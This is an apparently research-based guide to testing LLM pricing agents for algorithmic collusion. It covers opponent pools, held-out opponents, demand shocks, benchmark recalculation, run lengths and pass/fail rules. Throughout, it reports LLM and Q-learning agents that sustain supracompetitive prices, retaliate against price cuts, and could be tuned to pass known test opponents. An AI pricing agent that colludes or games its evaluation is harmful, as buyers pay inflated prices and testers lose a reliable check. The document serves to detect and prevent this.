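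There are no good figures for how many firms use each language model to set prices, but the evidence on other software is a little better. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe fixed rules as far more common in online retail than complex AI tools. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which 27 per cent of repricing companies called their algorithms self-learning, although these companies sell the software and the survey doesn't count the shops that use it. A pool for an online retailer should probably give fixed rules a large weight for now, and a tester should report the result under several plausible sets of weights.

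National market shares can also mislead, because competitors often buy from the same supplier. Suppose 40 per cent of hotels use a certain tool and a hotel has three local rivals. If each hotel chose its tool independently, the chance that all three rivals use this one would be 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. If hotels in the same town tend to choose the same supplier, the chance could approach 40 per cent. The pool should therefore include markets in which every agent is a copy of the same tool, and should weight them more heavily than independent draws would.

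A test should report more than the weighted average. Hillenbrand and colleagues had five configurations of language models design pricing rules and tested all 15 pairings equally often. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and the average was 3.55, about the same as for people who had no advice. But the average was 5.20 in the 15 of 75 markets where both rules came from models with reasoning switched on. Such markets will become more common if more sellers use reasoning models.

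### Opponents the developer hasn't seen

A developer that knows which opponents the test uses can tune its agent to them. In Lee's results, Gemini and Claude each had a fixed opening price, so an agent could easily identify either one in the first period and compete hard only against those two. A developer could also tune an agent this way unintentionally, by repeatedly adjusting it until it passes against the same opponents.

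The remedy is to withhold some opponents until the test. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, lets developers train their agents in an environment as they like, but evaluates them among agents they have never met. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* likewise proposes keeping certification tests off the public internet and refreshing them often.

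For pricing agents, the tester could publish part of the pool of opponents for developers to practise on and keep the rest private. The tester can keep secret which models it selected, their prompts, their opening prices and the fixed rules, but not the models themselves, since any developer can buy access to Gemini or Claude. Each kind of opponent, such as fixed rules or language models, should appear in both parts, so that a difference in results doesn't just reflect different kinds of opponent. If the candidate then prices competitively against the public opponents but not the private ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the test.

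Collusion can also be weaker against unfamiliar opponents. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a message recommending a particular tit-for-tat rule, with a button to adopt it. When these participants played each other, prices were 1.85 higher than in the group without advice. Hillenbrand and colleagues then took the rules that each group had designed for its first game and replayed them against the rules of the group without advice. In these match-ups, the recommendation raised prices by only 0.63. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers five games and the second only one, but part of the original effect evidently came from both sellers having seen the same advice. Tests against only outsiders would not detect that part, which is another reason to keep copies in the pool.

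The tester also needs to update the pool as vendors release new models. Lee calls the ranking of the four models a snapshot that won't last. A tester could review the pool every few months and replace opponents that few firms still use. Some opponents should stay the same so that results from different years are comparable. Fixed rules work well for this, as do models with downloadable weights, because the tester can keep a copy after the vendor replaces them. If competitors won't share their actual agents, the tester can approximate them with the same model and a plausible prompt.

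### The cost of covering every combination

Lee tested 11 of the 35 ways to fill four places with four models, ignoring order. Lee didn't test any market with exactly three firms on one model, or with two on one model and one each on two others. A tester with a single candidate needs fewer combinations, but the number still grows quickly. If the candidate has three rivals drawn from ten kinds of agent, there are 220 possible sets of rivals.

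Running 220 markets 20 times each, for 200 periods per run, would take 3.52 million answers from the agents, 20 times as many as the 176,000 in Lee's experiment. The replies in that experiment cost about $36 at list prices, and if each prompt was about 1,000 tokens long, the whole experiment cost a little over $100. All 220 markets would then cost roughly $2,100, which is affordable for one prompt and one kind of market. Testing ten prompts in five kinds of market would cost more than $100,000, even with the cheapest models and no reasoning.

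Time can be a tighter limit than money. Keppo and colleagues ran their models on their own hardware, and their 100 main runs took 2,235 hours, more than half of which went to the 30 runs with three to five sellers. Bichler and colleagues consider testing every combination infeasible.

More practically, the tester can draw a new set of rivals at random for each run, according to the weights. In Lee's market with all four models, the index varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. With that much variation, 200 runs would estimate the average index to within about 0.08. They would take 160,000 answers, slightly fewer than Lee's experiment used.

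Sampling is much less reliable for finding the worst market. If one set of rivals leads to monopoly prices but comes up in only 1 per cent of draws, 200 runs have a 13 per cent chance of missing it and will most likely include it only once or twice. The tester should therefore set aside some runs for markets that already look risky, such as one with four copies of the candidate, or one that pairs the candidate with a model that opens high and rarely changes its price. Rivals that follow fixed rules cost nothing to run, so the tester can try hundreds of them against the candidate and pay only for the candidate's answers.

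## Demand shocks, noise and information

Most of the experiments described so far took place in calm markets, with the same customers, costs and firms throughout. A calm market is convenient because the Nash and monopoly prices stay the same for the whole run, but it can mislead a tester in either direction. Agents may keep prices high only because nothing disturbs them, and fail the test for collusion that wouldn't last in a real market. Others may pass by pricing competitively while the market is calm, but raise their prices when costs jump and keep them high after costs fall again. Language models could plausibly do this, since the Gemini and Claude agents in Lee's experiment almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods.

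### Secret cheating and weak demand

Alder can punish Birch for a price cut only if it knows about the cut. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies collusion among firms that can't observe one another and face uncertain demand. The firms choose how much to produce and see only the resulting market price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, built a two-firm version for Q-learning agents. The market price is the level of demand, either 290 or 310 with equal chance, minus the two firms' total output. Production costs nothing. The firms earn the most together when each produces 75, which makes the price 140 or 160. If one firm secretly produces 95, its average profit rises from 11,250 to 12,350, and the price is 120 or 140. A rival that sees a price of 140 can't tell whether demand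 was weak or the other firm cheated. A price of 120 would still reveal the cheating, but no price can prove it when demand can take any value.

Green and Porter's firms deal with this by following a rule:

1. Each firm restricts its output, which keeps the market price high.
2. If the price falls below a trigger level, every firm increases its output, whatever caused the fall.
3. After a fixed number of periods, they all restrict output again.

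The price war must be long enough that the added risk of starting one outweighs the gain from cheating. Low prices caused by weak demand must also trigger a price war, because if firms forgave them, any cheat could blame weak demand. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even if nobody cheats. A tester who sees prices collapse after a month of weak demand can't conclude that the agents are competing.

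The Q-learning agents learned something similar, although they remembered only the last market price and so couldn't count how many periods a price war had lasted. They produced more when that price was lower, so price wars were most intense at the start and eased as the price recovered. The table gives the collusion index after training.

| What the agents saw | Steady demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
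|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past output | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only the past market price | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Hidden output and uncertain demand together weakened collusion but did not come close to ending it. When weak or strong demand tended to persist from one period to the next, the index was about 0.86 even with output hidden. However, these agents had at least 100,000 periods to adapt to the shocks. A pricing agent in its first recession has had no chance to adapt, so the experiment is better evidence about everyday noise than about a sudden change.

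### Why a boom can lower prices

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, assumed instead that firms see each other's past prices and know current demand before they set a price. A temporary boom raises the gain from undercutting because there are more customers today, but it doesn't change the profit lost to later punishment, which depends on the average number of customers in later periods.

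Suppose the four shops in the standard market have a discount factor of 0.65 and charge the monopoly price of 2.054. The most profitable price cut gains a shop 0.154 at once. If the market then returns to the Nash price for good, the shop loses about 0.12 in every later period, which is worth 0.222 today, so it does not cut its price. Now suppose the number of customers triples for one period, and such booms are rare enough to ignore when adding up future losses. The gain from the cut triples to 0.46 while the loss stays at 0.222, so the cut becomes profitable.

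The shops can keep colluding by lowering the shared price to about 1.83. At that price, the most profitable price cut gains only 0.222, even with three times the customers. The Nash price doesn't change, because more customers of the same kind don't affect how each one chooses. The price index therefore falls from 1 to 0.69 during the boom, although the shops are colluding as much as they can. A lasting boom wouldn't have this effect, because it would also raise the future losses.

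Rotemberg and Saloner argued against the usual view that price wars happen in recessions. They pointed to price wars between American railroads in the 1880s and between carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions.

Q-learning agents can also learn to cut prices in booms. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, had two agents sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce, with demand varying randomly between weak and strong. The monopoly price was 3 in weak demand and 5 in strong demand. With discount factors between roughly 0.70 and 0.85, the most common result was a fairly high price in weak demand and a price close to the competitive level in strong demand. A tester who checked the trained agents only in strong demand could easily pass them.

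When the agents were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.96, about half the runs ended with both agents charging the same price in weak and strong demand, on average 2.66. That is 89 per cent of the monopoly price for weak demand but only 53 per cent of the monopoly price for strong demand. Theory predicts that firms this patient will charge more in a boom, so a tester can't rely on any one pattern of prices over the business cycle as a sign of collusion.

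### Shocks a tester can impose

A tester has to decide how long a shock lasts. After a temporary shock, competitive agents should return to the old Nash price, and after a lasting one they should settle near the new one. A lasting shock is probably harder for colluding agents to adjust to, because they need a new shared price and can't discuss it. They may undercut each other for a while, or keep the old price even though it is now less profitable for them than another shared price would be.

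The shock can affect every firm or only one. When only Alder's costs rise, rivals that are competing hardly change their prices. If rivals match most of Alder's price increase, they may be coordinating. The tester also chooses whether the agents learn of the shock before setting prices. Competitive agents can adjust at once if they know about it, but otherwise they have to infer it from their sales. Colluding agents that can see the shock may cut prices during booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner describe. If they can see neither the shock nor each other's prices, a drop in sales may set off a price war.

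Finally, the tester chooses what changes. The table shows how several lasting changes would affect the four-shop market.

| Change | New Nash price | New monopoly price | Competitive agents | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.331 | 2.054 | | |
| Three times as many customers | 1.331 | 2.054 | No change | No change, but possibly a price cut if the boom is temporary |
| Outside option rises from 0 to 1 | 1.290 | 1.429 | Small cut | Large cut, or the old price with few sales |
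| Every shop's unit cost rises by 0.20 | 1.529 | 2.106 | Pass on nearly all of it | Pass on about a quarter |
| Only Alder's unit cost rises by 0.20 | Alder 1.495, others 1.345 | Alder 2.226, others 2.026 | Alder raises its price, others barely move | Others may follow Alder up, or Alder may absorb the cost |
| A fifth shop opens | 1.312 | 2.097 | Small cut | A price war with the newcomer, or a high price that it joins |

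The last column is less certain than the others, because firms that collude tacitly needn't reach the monopoly price. The responses to a cost rise also depend on the demand formula, and under some other formulas a monopolist passes on more of the rise than competing firms do.

Changing the number of customers is a particularly useful shock because it leaves both benchmarks unchanged, so any change in the agents' prices must have another cause. Agents competing for only one period would have no reason to cut prices in a short, announced boom, so a cut suggests that the agents may be taking possible retaliation into account. The cut could also come from confusion, which the tester can check by repeating the shock with rivals that never retaliate.

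### Recalculating the benchmark

Most other shocks move the benchmarks. Suppose a supermarket begins to sell the same kettle at its cost of 1.00. This raises the outside option from 0 to 1, and its weight in the demand formula from 1 to exp(4), or 54.6. The Nash price still solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), but each shop's share q falls from 24.6 to 13.9 per cent, so the price falls to 1.290. The monopoly price falls much further, to 1.429, because raising all four prices together now drives many customers to the supermarket.

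| Price at all four shops after the shock | Price index, old benchmarks | Price index, new benchmarks | Collusion index, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.290 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.331 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 1.43 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.054 | 1 | 5.5 | −5.7 |

A tester who kept the old benchmarks would give a price of 1.43 an index of 0.14 and probably call it competitive, although it is the monopoly price. The new benchmarks can also mislead if the tester applies them right after the shock. Agents that had been competing and haven't yet reacted get a collusion index of 0.52, because the old Nash price is now nearly a third of the way to the monopoly price.

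The gap between the Nash and monopoly prices has also shrunk from 0.72 to 0.14, so a price difference of 0.05 now moves the price index by 0.36 instead of 0.07. Monopoly profit is only 11 per cent above Nash profit. With so little to gain from collusion, a pass in this market alone is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in one where collusion is more profitable. The tester should calculate the benchmarks for each period, report the periods just after a shock separately, and give the price gap in money as well as the index.

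### What researchers have tried with language models

Calvano and colleagues found in their original pricing experiment that Q-learning agents still colluded when firms had different costs or demand, or when demand varied at random. Fish and colleagues repeated two of these checks with GPT-4 in early 2024.

To simulate random demand, they drew the outside option afresh each period from −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and told the agents in both prompts that market conditions were constantly changing. Over 21 runs for each prompt, prices again settled above the Nash price, and the profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt. But the shocks were tiny. They moved the benchmark prices by less than 0.1 per cent, and even at the monopoly price they changed a firm's sales by only 5 or 6 per cent. The agents could also see each other's prices, so the noise couldn't hide a price cut.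 The check shows that a little randomness in sales doesn't stop GPT-4 agents from keeping prices high, but it doesn't test Green and Porter's mechanism.

To test unequal demand, Fish and colleagues raised the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75 and ran each prompt 12 times. Both firms still charged more than their Nash prices, and the firm with the better product charged and earned more than its rival. The demand formula gives Nash prices of 1.344 for the ordinary product and 1.855 for the better one, and a monopoly price of 2.384 for both. Each firm needs its own benchmark, because a price of 1.85 is competitive for the better product but about halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price for the ordinary one.

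There is very little work on larger shocks. In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a market in which 20 language models bid for stock and resell it. The simulator includes stress scenarios, but the researchers switched them all off for the published experiments to keep the economy steady. In the pricing tasks of *EconEvals* (2025), the best price changes over time in a predictable pattern, and the score measures how well the agent tracks it. This is a useful test of competence, but an agent could score well and still collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried using a two-firm pricing market to study collusion after a change of incentives or partner, but dropped it because even new agents didn't price competitively, so there was no competitive baseline to compare the old ones with.

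None of these experiments lets language-model agents settle, then applies a large, lasting shock and compares their prices with recalculated benchmarks. Testers can do this cheaply by saving a settled market and continuing it twice, once with the shock and once without. Until someone runs this test, nobody can say whether a recession would end high prices among language-model agents or lead the agents to settle on a new price.

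### What the agents should be able to see

Agents that can see rivals' prices learn more easily both to compete and to coordinate. An agent given its rival's price and the way customers choose can calculate what every other price would have earned without trying it. In the market with identical goods that Bichler and colleagues used, pairs of conventional learning programs with this information reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000. But visible prices also let rivals retaliate against every cut, which makes high prices easier to maintain.

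However, hiding information from agents doesn't reliably prevent collusion. With steady demand, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents colluded more when they saw only the market price than when they saw both firms' output. One likely reason is that seeing only the price made their table of scores smaller, so they got more practice with each situation.

Unequal information can make a market look safer than it is. When Ye let only one agent see the state of demand, the other agent mistook its price cuts during booms for undercutting, and the resulting price wars kept prices low in both weak and strong demand. Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices when only one of two language-model agents could see its rival's past prices. If a tester gives the candidate agent a demand forecast that its rivals lack, the agent may pass for that reason alone, then collude once competitors buy the same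 forecast.

A sensible first test gives each agent the information it would have in use. Lee's agents received all four prices but only their own sales and profit, which is about what an online shop knows. A supplier that negotiates prices privately knows much less, so its agent should receive only its own contracts and perhaps a market average. The tester can then repeat the runs with rival prices shown or hidden, and with demand news sent to all agents, one or none.

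The tester should record every price and every shock, whatever the agents can see. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, measure retaliation by how differently an agent prices after a rival's cut and after cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that labelling errors weaken this signal. If theory guarantees a difference of at least 0.30, but one in ten periods under each label is mislabelled, the guaranteed difference drops to 0.10. A tester who has recorded the shocks can avoid most of these errors.

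## The length of the test and the agent's patience

Testers have to let a market settle before they shock it, and agents differ enormously in how long that takes. Knowing the length of a run can also change how agents behave. "Horizon" can refer to the number of periods in a run, how long the agent believes the market will last, or the agent's discount factor. Here it means only the number of periods. An agent in a 200-period test may expect the market to continue for years and value next year's profit almost as much as this week's.

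### How patient a colluding firm has to be

Suppose the four kettle shops all charge the same high price, and each expects any price cut to return the market to the Nash price for good. Let πC be a shop's profit per period while they collude, πD its profit in the period when it undercuts the others, and πN its Nash profit. A shop that never undercuts earns πC every period, which is worth πC/(1 − δ) today. A shop that undercuts earns πD once and πN in every later period, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the shop does at least as well by keeping its price high when

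πC ≥ (1 − δ)πD + δπN

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (πD − πC) ÷ (πD − πN)

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from the cut. The bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later period.

The profit at the monopoly price of 2.054, πC, is 0.2011, and πN is 0.0815. A shop's most profitable price cut is to about 1.605, which wins it 58.7 per cent of customers and raises its profit to 0.355. The critical discount factor is therefore (0.355 − 0.2011) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815), or 0.56.

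The calculation should use the most profitable price cut. Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula for a model in which firms can charge only the collusive price or the Nash price. If the four shops had only those two choices, undercutting would mean charging 1.331 and earning 0.268, and the critical discount factor would be 0.36, which is far too low for agents that can choose any price.

The threshold also depends on the price the shops are trying to maintain and on how they punish a cut.

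| Four-shop market | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| Monopoly price, permanent return to Nash prices | 0.56 |
| Price of 1.69, halfway between Nash and monopoly | 0.33 |
| Monopoly price, rivals notice only half of all cuts | 0.72 |
| Monopoly price, price war of two periods | 0.74 |
| Monopoly price, price war of one period | None is high enough |

The third row uses a second formula from Keppo and colleagues, which multiplies the later loss by the chance that a rival notices the cut. In other markets, a one-period price war can be enough to deter a cut. In the market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a cut raises a firm's profit from 120 to 180, but one period of punishment leaves it with 30 instead of 120. With a discount factor of δ, the cut doesn't pay if 90δ is at least 60, so the critical discount factor is two thirds. If the rival charged nothing forever, the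 critical discount factor would be one third.

Real firms are nearly always patient enough. If a shop values profit a year from now at 10 per cent less than profit today, its discount factor is about 0.998 per week. Even if it set prices only once a year, the figure would be 0.90. The discount factors used in experiments often imply much less patience than they seem to. The 0.95 that Keppo and colleagues gave their patient agents would, at one price a week, make a dollar of profit next year worth about 7 cents today. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour makes next year's profit worth practically nothing, a fraction with 76 zeros after the decimal point. We can therefore learn little about most shops from a test with an impatient agent.

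### Known and unknown endings

As in the kettle example, shops that know which period is their last have a reason to cut prices then, and therefore in every earlier period too. A test that announces its last period could therefore pass an agent that would collude in a real market, which has no announced last period.

The argument holds only if the market has a single Nash price. In the delegation experiment's market, the prices 0, 1 and 2 are all Nash prices. Two firms could plan to finish at 2, where each earns 60, and threaten to finish at 0 if either cuts its price earlier. A firm that cut early would then lose profit in the last period.

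Language models follow this reasoning only in part. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games, mostly versions of the choice that faced Alder and Birch, and told them the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Cooperation did not unravel from the last round back to the first in any of these models. A tester who measured only the final round would conclude that Gemini competes and would miss its earlier cooperation.

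Smaller models may not adjust their play to the number of rounds left. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested open models from the Qwen 2.5 family in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known end, but they didn't contribute less in the last round.

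Economists who run experiments with people usually end each game at random so that participants don't know which period will be the last. In the delegation experiment, each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every period. The researchers drew the lengths in advance and didn't tell the participants what they were. The five games lasted 102 periods in total, close to the 100 expected at these odds, and the first lasted 56. A 95 per cent chance of continuing has the same effect on incentives as a discount factor of 0.95. If the agent also discounts future profit at 0.95, its effective discount factor is about 0.90.

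A random ending would make many runs of a market test too short. With a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each period, about half would end within 14 periods and only 21 per cent would last beyond 30. One solution is to guarantee a minimum of, say, 200 periods and draw the ending at random after that. No period is then certain in advance to be the last, and every run is long enough to measure.

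The simpler solution is to fix the length and hide it. Lee told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. If the agents aren't told the length, the end counts as unknown even when every run has the same length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. Theory allows steady cooperation when the end is unknown, as it was for the models tested, because the prompt never mentioned the length. The earlier version judged them against the theory for a game known to last 15 rounds, which made their cooperation look like a departure from theory.

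Telling agents nothing about when the test ends may affect them differently from telling them that the ending is unknown. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents told nothing about the ending seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the market unstable. Stating a probability can also have unexpected effects. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini models cooperated less as the chance that the game would end after each round rose from 10 to 75 per cent, while OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent. *Coopshift* (2026) compared a prompt that announced the final round with one that gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked agents to aim for long-run points. The second prompt raised cooperation in some games and lowered it in others.

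The tester should use the deployer's own prompt unchanged, even if it doesn't mention an ending. If that omission makes prices unstable in the test, it may do the same after deployment. A second set of runs can tell the agent that the end is unknown, which makes the results easier to compare with published experiments.

### How long agents take to settle

Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within the first 30 periods, and markets of four Claude agents settled in 10 to 15. Conventional learning programs can take thousands of times as long. The table converts some typical figures into calendar time.

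| Agents | Periods to settle | One price an hour | One price a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models (Lee) | 30 | Just over a day | 7 months |
| Four language models (Keppo and colleagues) | 542 | 23 days | 10 years |
| Two learners that can calculate what every price would have earned (Bichler and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 | Up to 14 months | Up to 192 years |
| Soft actor-critic learners (Frick) | 50,000 | 6 years | 960 years |
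| Learners that know only their own results (Bichler and colleagues) | 600,000 (median) | 68 years | 11,500 years |
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | About 1 million | 114 years | 19,200 years |

Frick explains why Q-learning is slow. With 15 prices and a one-period memory, each agent has 3,375 scores to learn. Trying each one 20 times at random would take 67,500 periods. But an agent can't learn to collude while its rival is pricing at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts. The agents have to spend most of their time charging the price with the highest current score, so learning takes far longer.

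Frick's soft actor-critic agents use neural networks, so the result of charging one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. This cut the learning time to about 50,000 periods, or about six years if each period is an hour. But the agents' punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of simulations. Six years is also longer than the couple of years that Assad and colleagues found in data from German petrol stations, where margins rose gradually after nearby competitors adopted pricing software.

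No single test length suits all these agents. After 300 periods, a new Q-learning agent is still pricing mostly at random, so a high or low average means little. A million periods with four language models would require 4 million answers, 23 times as many as Lee's whole experiment. The length should depend on the slowest learner in the market, unless the tester trains that learner beforehand. A firm would probably also train it before deployment, since it could otherwise take a century to learn.

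Slow learning can also look like stable collusion. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices should eventually reach the Nash price in a class of pricing games. At high discount factors, however, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially. Customers would overpay for years in the meantime, as they would under collusion. In a test of ordinary length, prices would stay high, and testers might mistake this for collusion, although agents without memory cannot punish a rival's price cut.

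### When to stop a run

Lee first ran markets of identical agents for 300 periods. The markets that settled did so within 200 periods, and the results for periods 151 to 200 were almost the same as for periods 251 to 300, so the main experiment used 200. The GPT markets still hadn't settled after 300 periods, and there is no reason to expect they would have settled in another hundred.

The pilot didn't include mixed markets, where 200 periods seem less likely to be enough. In the market with all four models, the average collusion index fell from about 0.28 in periods 101 to 150 to 0.02 in the last 50, so the market was still changing when the runs ended.

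Lee's software could also stop a run as soon as prices settled, which would have saved money. Lee decided against this because some markets in the pilot changed after the software would have stopped them. This happened more with some models than others, so stopping early would have biased the comparison.

Single runs by Bichler and colleagues show late price changes in both directions. In one, two language-model agents kept prices low and volatile for about 45 periods, then moved to the highest allowed price and stayed near it, so they would have passed a 40-period test. In another, a language-model agent held its price high while a learning algorithm kept undercutting it slightly. After about 200 periods it abandoned the high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19, roughly a third of the way from cost to the maximum.

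Keppo and colleagues did stop early, but their rule, a gap of at most 5 per cent between sellers' prices, ignores whether prices are changing over time. Two agents that charged the same price and raised it by a cent every period would satisfy the rule, while two agents whose prices stayed constant but 6 per cent apart never would.

### Rules for a language-model test

A run of 200 periods is a reasonable starting point. The first 100 are a warm-up, which leaves a wide margin, since most of the markets that settled in Lee's study needed only 30. The tester measures the result over the last 50 periods, as both Lee and Fish and colleagues did, and uses the 50 before them as a check. Any conventional learner in the market should finish training before period 1.

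The market counts as settled if no more than five of the last 50 periods contain a price change larger than 0.005 (Lee's rule) and the collusion index differs by less than 0.1 between the last two 50-period blocks. The second condition detects slow drift. In Lee's Claude markets, the index typically varied by about 0.03 between blocks of the same run, while in the market with all four models it varied by about 0.27.

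If the market hasn't settled, the tester can extend the run to 400 periods and then stop, whether or not it has settled by then. The tester must keep unsettled runs in the results, because otherwise a market like Lee's with four GPT agents, which never settled, would have no results. For these runs, the tester should report the highest and lowest block averages as well as the final one.

Markets that have settled need a late restart because they may still break down. The tester saves the market at period 200, including every agent's notes and price history, and later continues several copies for another 300 periods each. If a settled market has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking down in each period, the tester would see a breakdown 22 per cent of the time in a 50-period window and 78 per cent of the time in a 300-period continuation. The copies share the same first 200 periods, so they don't count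 as separate runs when the tester decides how many runs are enough.

These numbers should depend on how often the shop sets prices. At one price a week, 200 periods is almost four years, and the shop will probably replace the model long before then. The first year is only 52 periods, and prices may not settle for the first 30. The tester should therefore also report the average over the first 52 periods, including the warm-up, because an agent that opens at 3.00 and takes months to come down harms customers even if it ends at the Nash price.

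If an agent sets a price every hour, 200 periods last just over eight days. A full year is 8,760 periods, or about 35,000 answers for four agents, a fifth of the number in Lee's experiment. That would cost about $20 with the cheapest models, so a tester could easily add a few year-long runs. But a 20-period price history, which covers almost five months for the shop that sets prices weekly, covers less than a day here. The agent can't compare this Saturday with last Saturday unless its notes include last Saturday's results. And if customers take a day to notice a new price, an agent that sets prices hourly will judge the price before it has affected sales, so the simulated market should include that delay too.

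## Pass or fail on the market outcome

When the runs are over, the tester has a set of price paths and needs a verdict. The simplest approach ignores how the agent reasons and looks at what buyers end up paying. The argument for it has three steps:

1. High prices harm buyers, whatever reasoning lies behind them.
2. An agent's individual prices and messages don't reveal this harm.
3. The tester should therefore judge the agent by the market that results.

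### Do the reasons for a high price matter?

Keppo and colleagues defend the first step by comparing software with managers. They argue that nobody can verify whether two executives keep prices high through game theory or habit, and that customers pay the same either way. However, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in *Protecting Consumers from High Prices Due to AI* that legal liability depends on the process behind high prices rather than the prices themselves.

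Many economists and lawyers object that a high price doesn't prove collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which prices reach collusive levels even though firms have no way to collude, openly or tacitly. It concludes that a joint price rise isn't evidence of collusion without other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about German and European law.

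Both are right about what a court needs, but a pre-launch test doesn't determine legal liability. A manufacturer can hold back a heater that overheats without first proving who was at fault. The tester should describe a market that fails the test as supracompetitive, not collusive.

Another objection is that high prices without threats must come from a mistake, which the firm will correct once it notices the lost profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that this isn't always true. The result is easiest to see in a market where Alder and Birch sell identical goods that cost nothing to make, and customers buy from the cheaper shop at any price up to 1. The competitive price is close to 0.

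Suppose Birch draws its price at random each week and never reacts to Alder. In 37 per cent of weeks it charges a price of 1, and in the rest it charges less, with a 0.37/p chance that its price is above p. Alder uses a learning algorithm that looks for the most profitable price. It makes the sale every week if it charges 0.37, in 74 per cent of weeks if it charges 0.50, and in 37 per cent of weeks if it charges just under 1. Alder earns about 0.37 a week at each of these prices. A tiny change to Birch's probabilities makes the highest of them the most profitable, so Alder settles there. Birch then undercuts Alder in most weeks and also earns about 0.37 a week.

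Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although neither shop has threatened the other. Neither shop is making an obvious mistake, since both would earn almost nothing under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue whenever one uses an algorithm from a broad class of learners and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. For a narrower class of learners, they find a pair of algorithms from which neither seller could gain by switching.

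Q-learning firms can lock in high prices permanently without punishing each other, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), so a test that looks only for punishment would miss this. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market. Passing or failing agents on the market outcome therefore seems sound for a test meant to protect buyers.

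### What the outcome can miss

The second step is true of single prices, but an examiner might learn more from the agent's whole pricing rule, which Harrington proposes testing instead. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) do this for Q-learning agents in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. They find the price each agent would charge after every possible pair of prices, then look for signs of punishment in how prices move from one pair to the next.

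With two firms and three possible prices, a tester has only nine price pairs to check. A language-model agent that is given four firms' prices over 20 periods could face about 10⁹⁴ histories, even with only 15 possible prices. Nobody can check such an agent's complete pricing rule, but a tester can still force a price cut and watch the response. Keppo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call measuring outcomes the only feasible diagnostic for these agents.

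Eschenbaum and Meylahn also raise the best objection to the third step. Their small market has 101 equilibria, and in 28 of them prices end up at the competitive level from most starting points. In 27 of those 28, the firms would also keep a higher price if they started there, because any cut would permanently return prices to the Nash level. A tester whose runs all started elsewhere would observe only competitive prices.

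The remedy is to begin some runs with an invented history of high prices, which is easy when the agent reads its history as text. If prices stay high in those runs, the problem is now visible in the market outcome.

### Three rules for the same four markets

To turn "prices should be competitive" into a rule, the tester has to choose an index, a limit, and whether the limit applies to the average or to each run. Lee's four homogeneous markets, with 20 runs each, show how much these choices matter. The table applies a limit of 0.3 to both the average collusion index and the average price index, and a limit of one supracompetitive run in 20. A run counts as supracompetitive if Lee classed it as near-monopoly, partly collusive or priced well above the monopoly level.

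| Market | Average collusion index | Average price index | Supracompetitive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72, fail | 1.33, fail | 20 of 20, fail |
| Four Claude | 0.79, fail | 0.80, fail | 20 of 20, fail |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24, pass | 0.24, pass | 10 of 20, fail |
| Four GPT | −0.15, pass | 1.78, fail | 18 of 20, fail |

GPT passes under the first rule because its prices were mostly so high that profits fell. Using the price index corrects that error, but DeepSeek still passes because its average combines ten runs near the Nash price with five near monopoly profit and five in between. Customers in a town with monopoly prices gain nothing from competition in another town, which is a good reason to limit the share of bad runs.

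The share of runs that fail is the same whether the overcharges are slight or reach the monopoly price, so the tester should also report the average overcharge in those runs. Prices below cost, which GPT set in two runs, suggest a malfunction, so the tester should report such runs separately.

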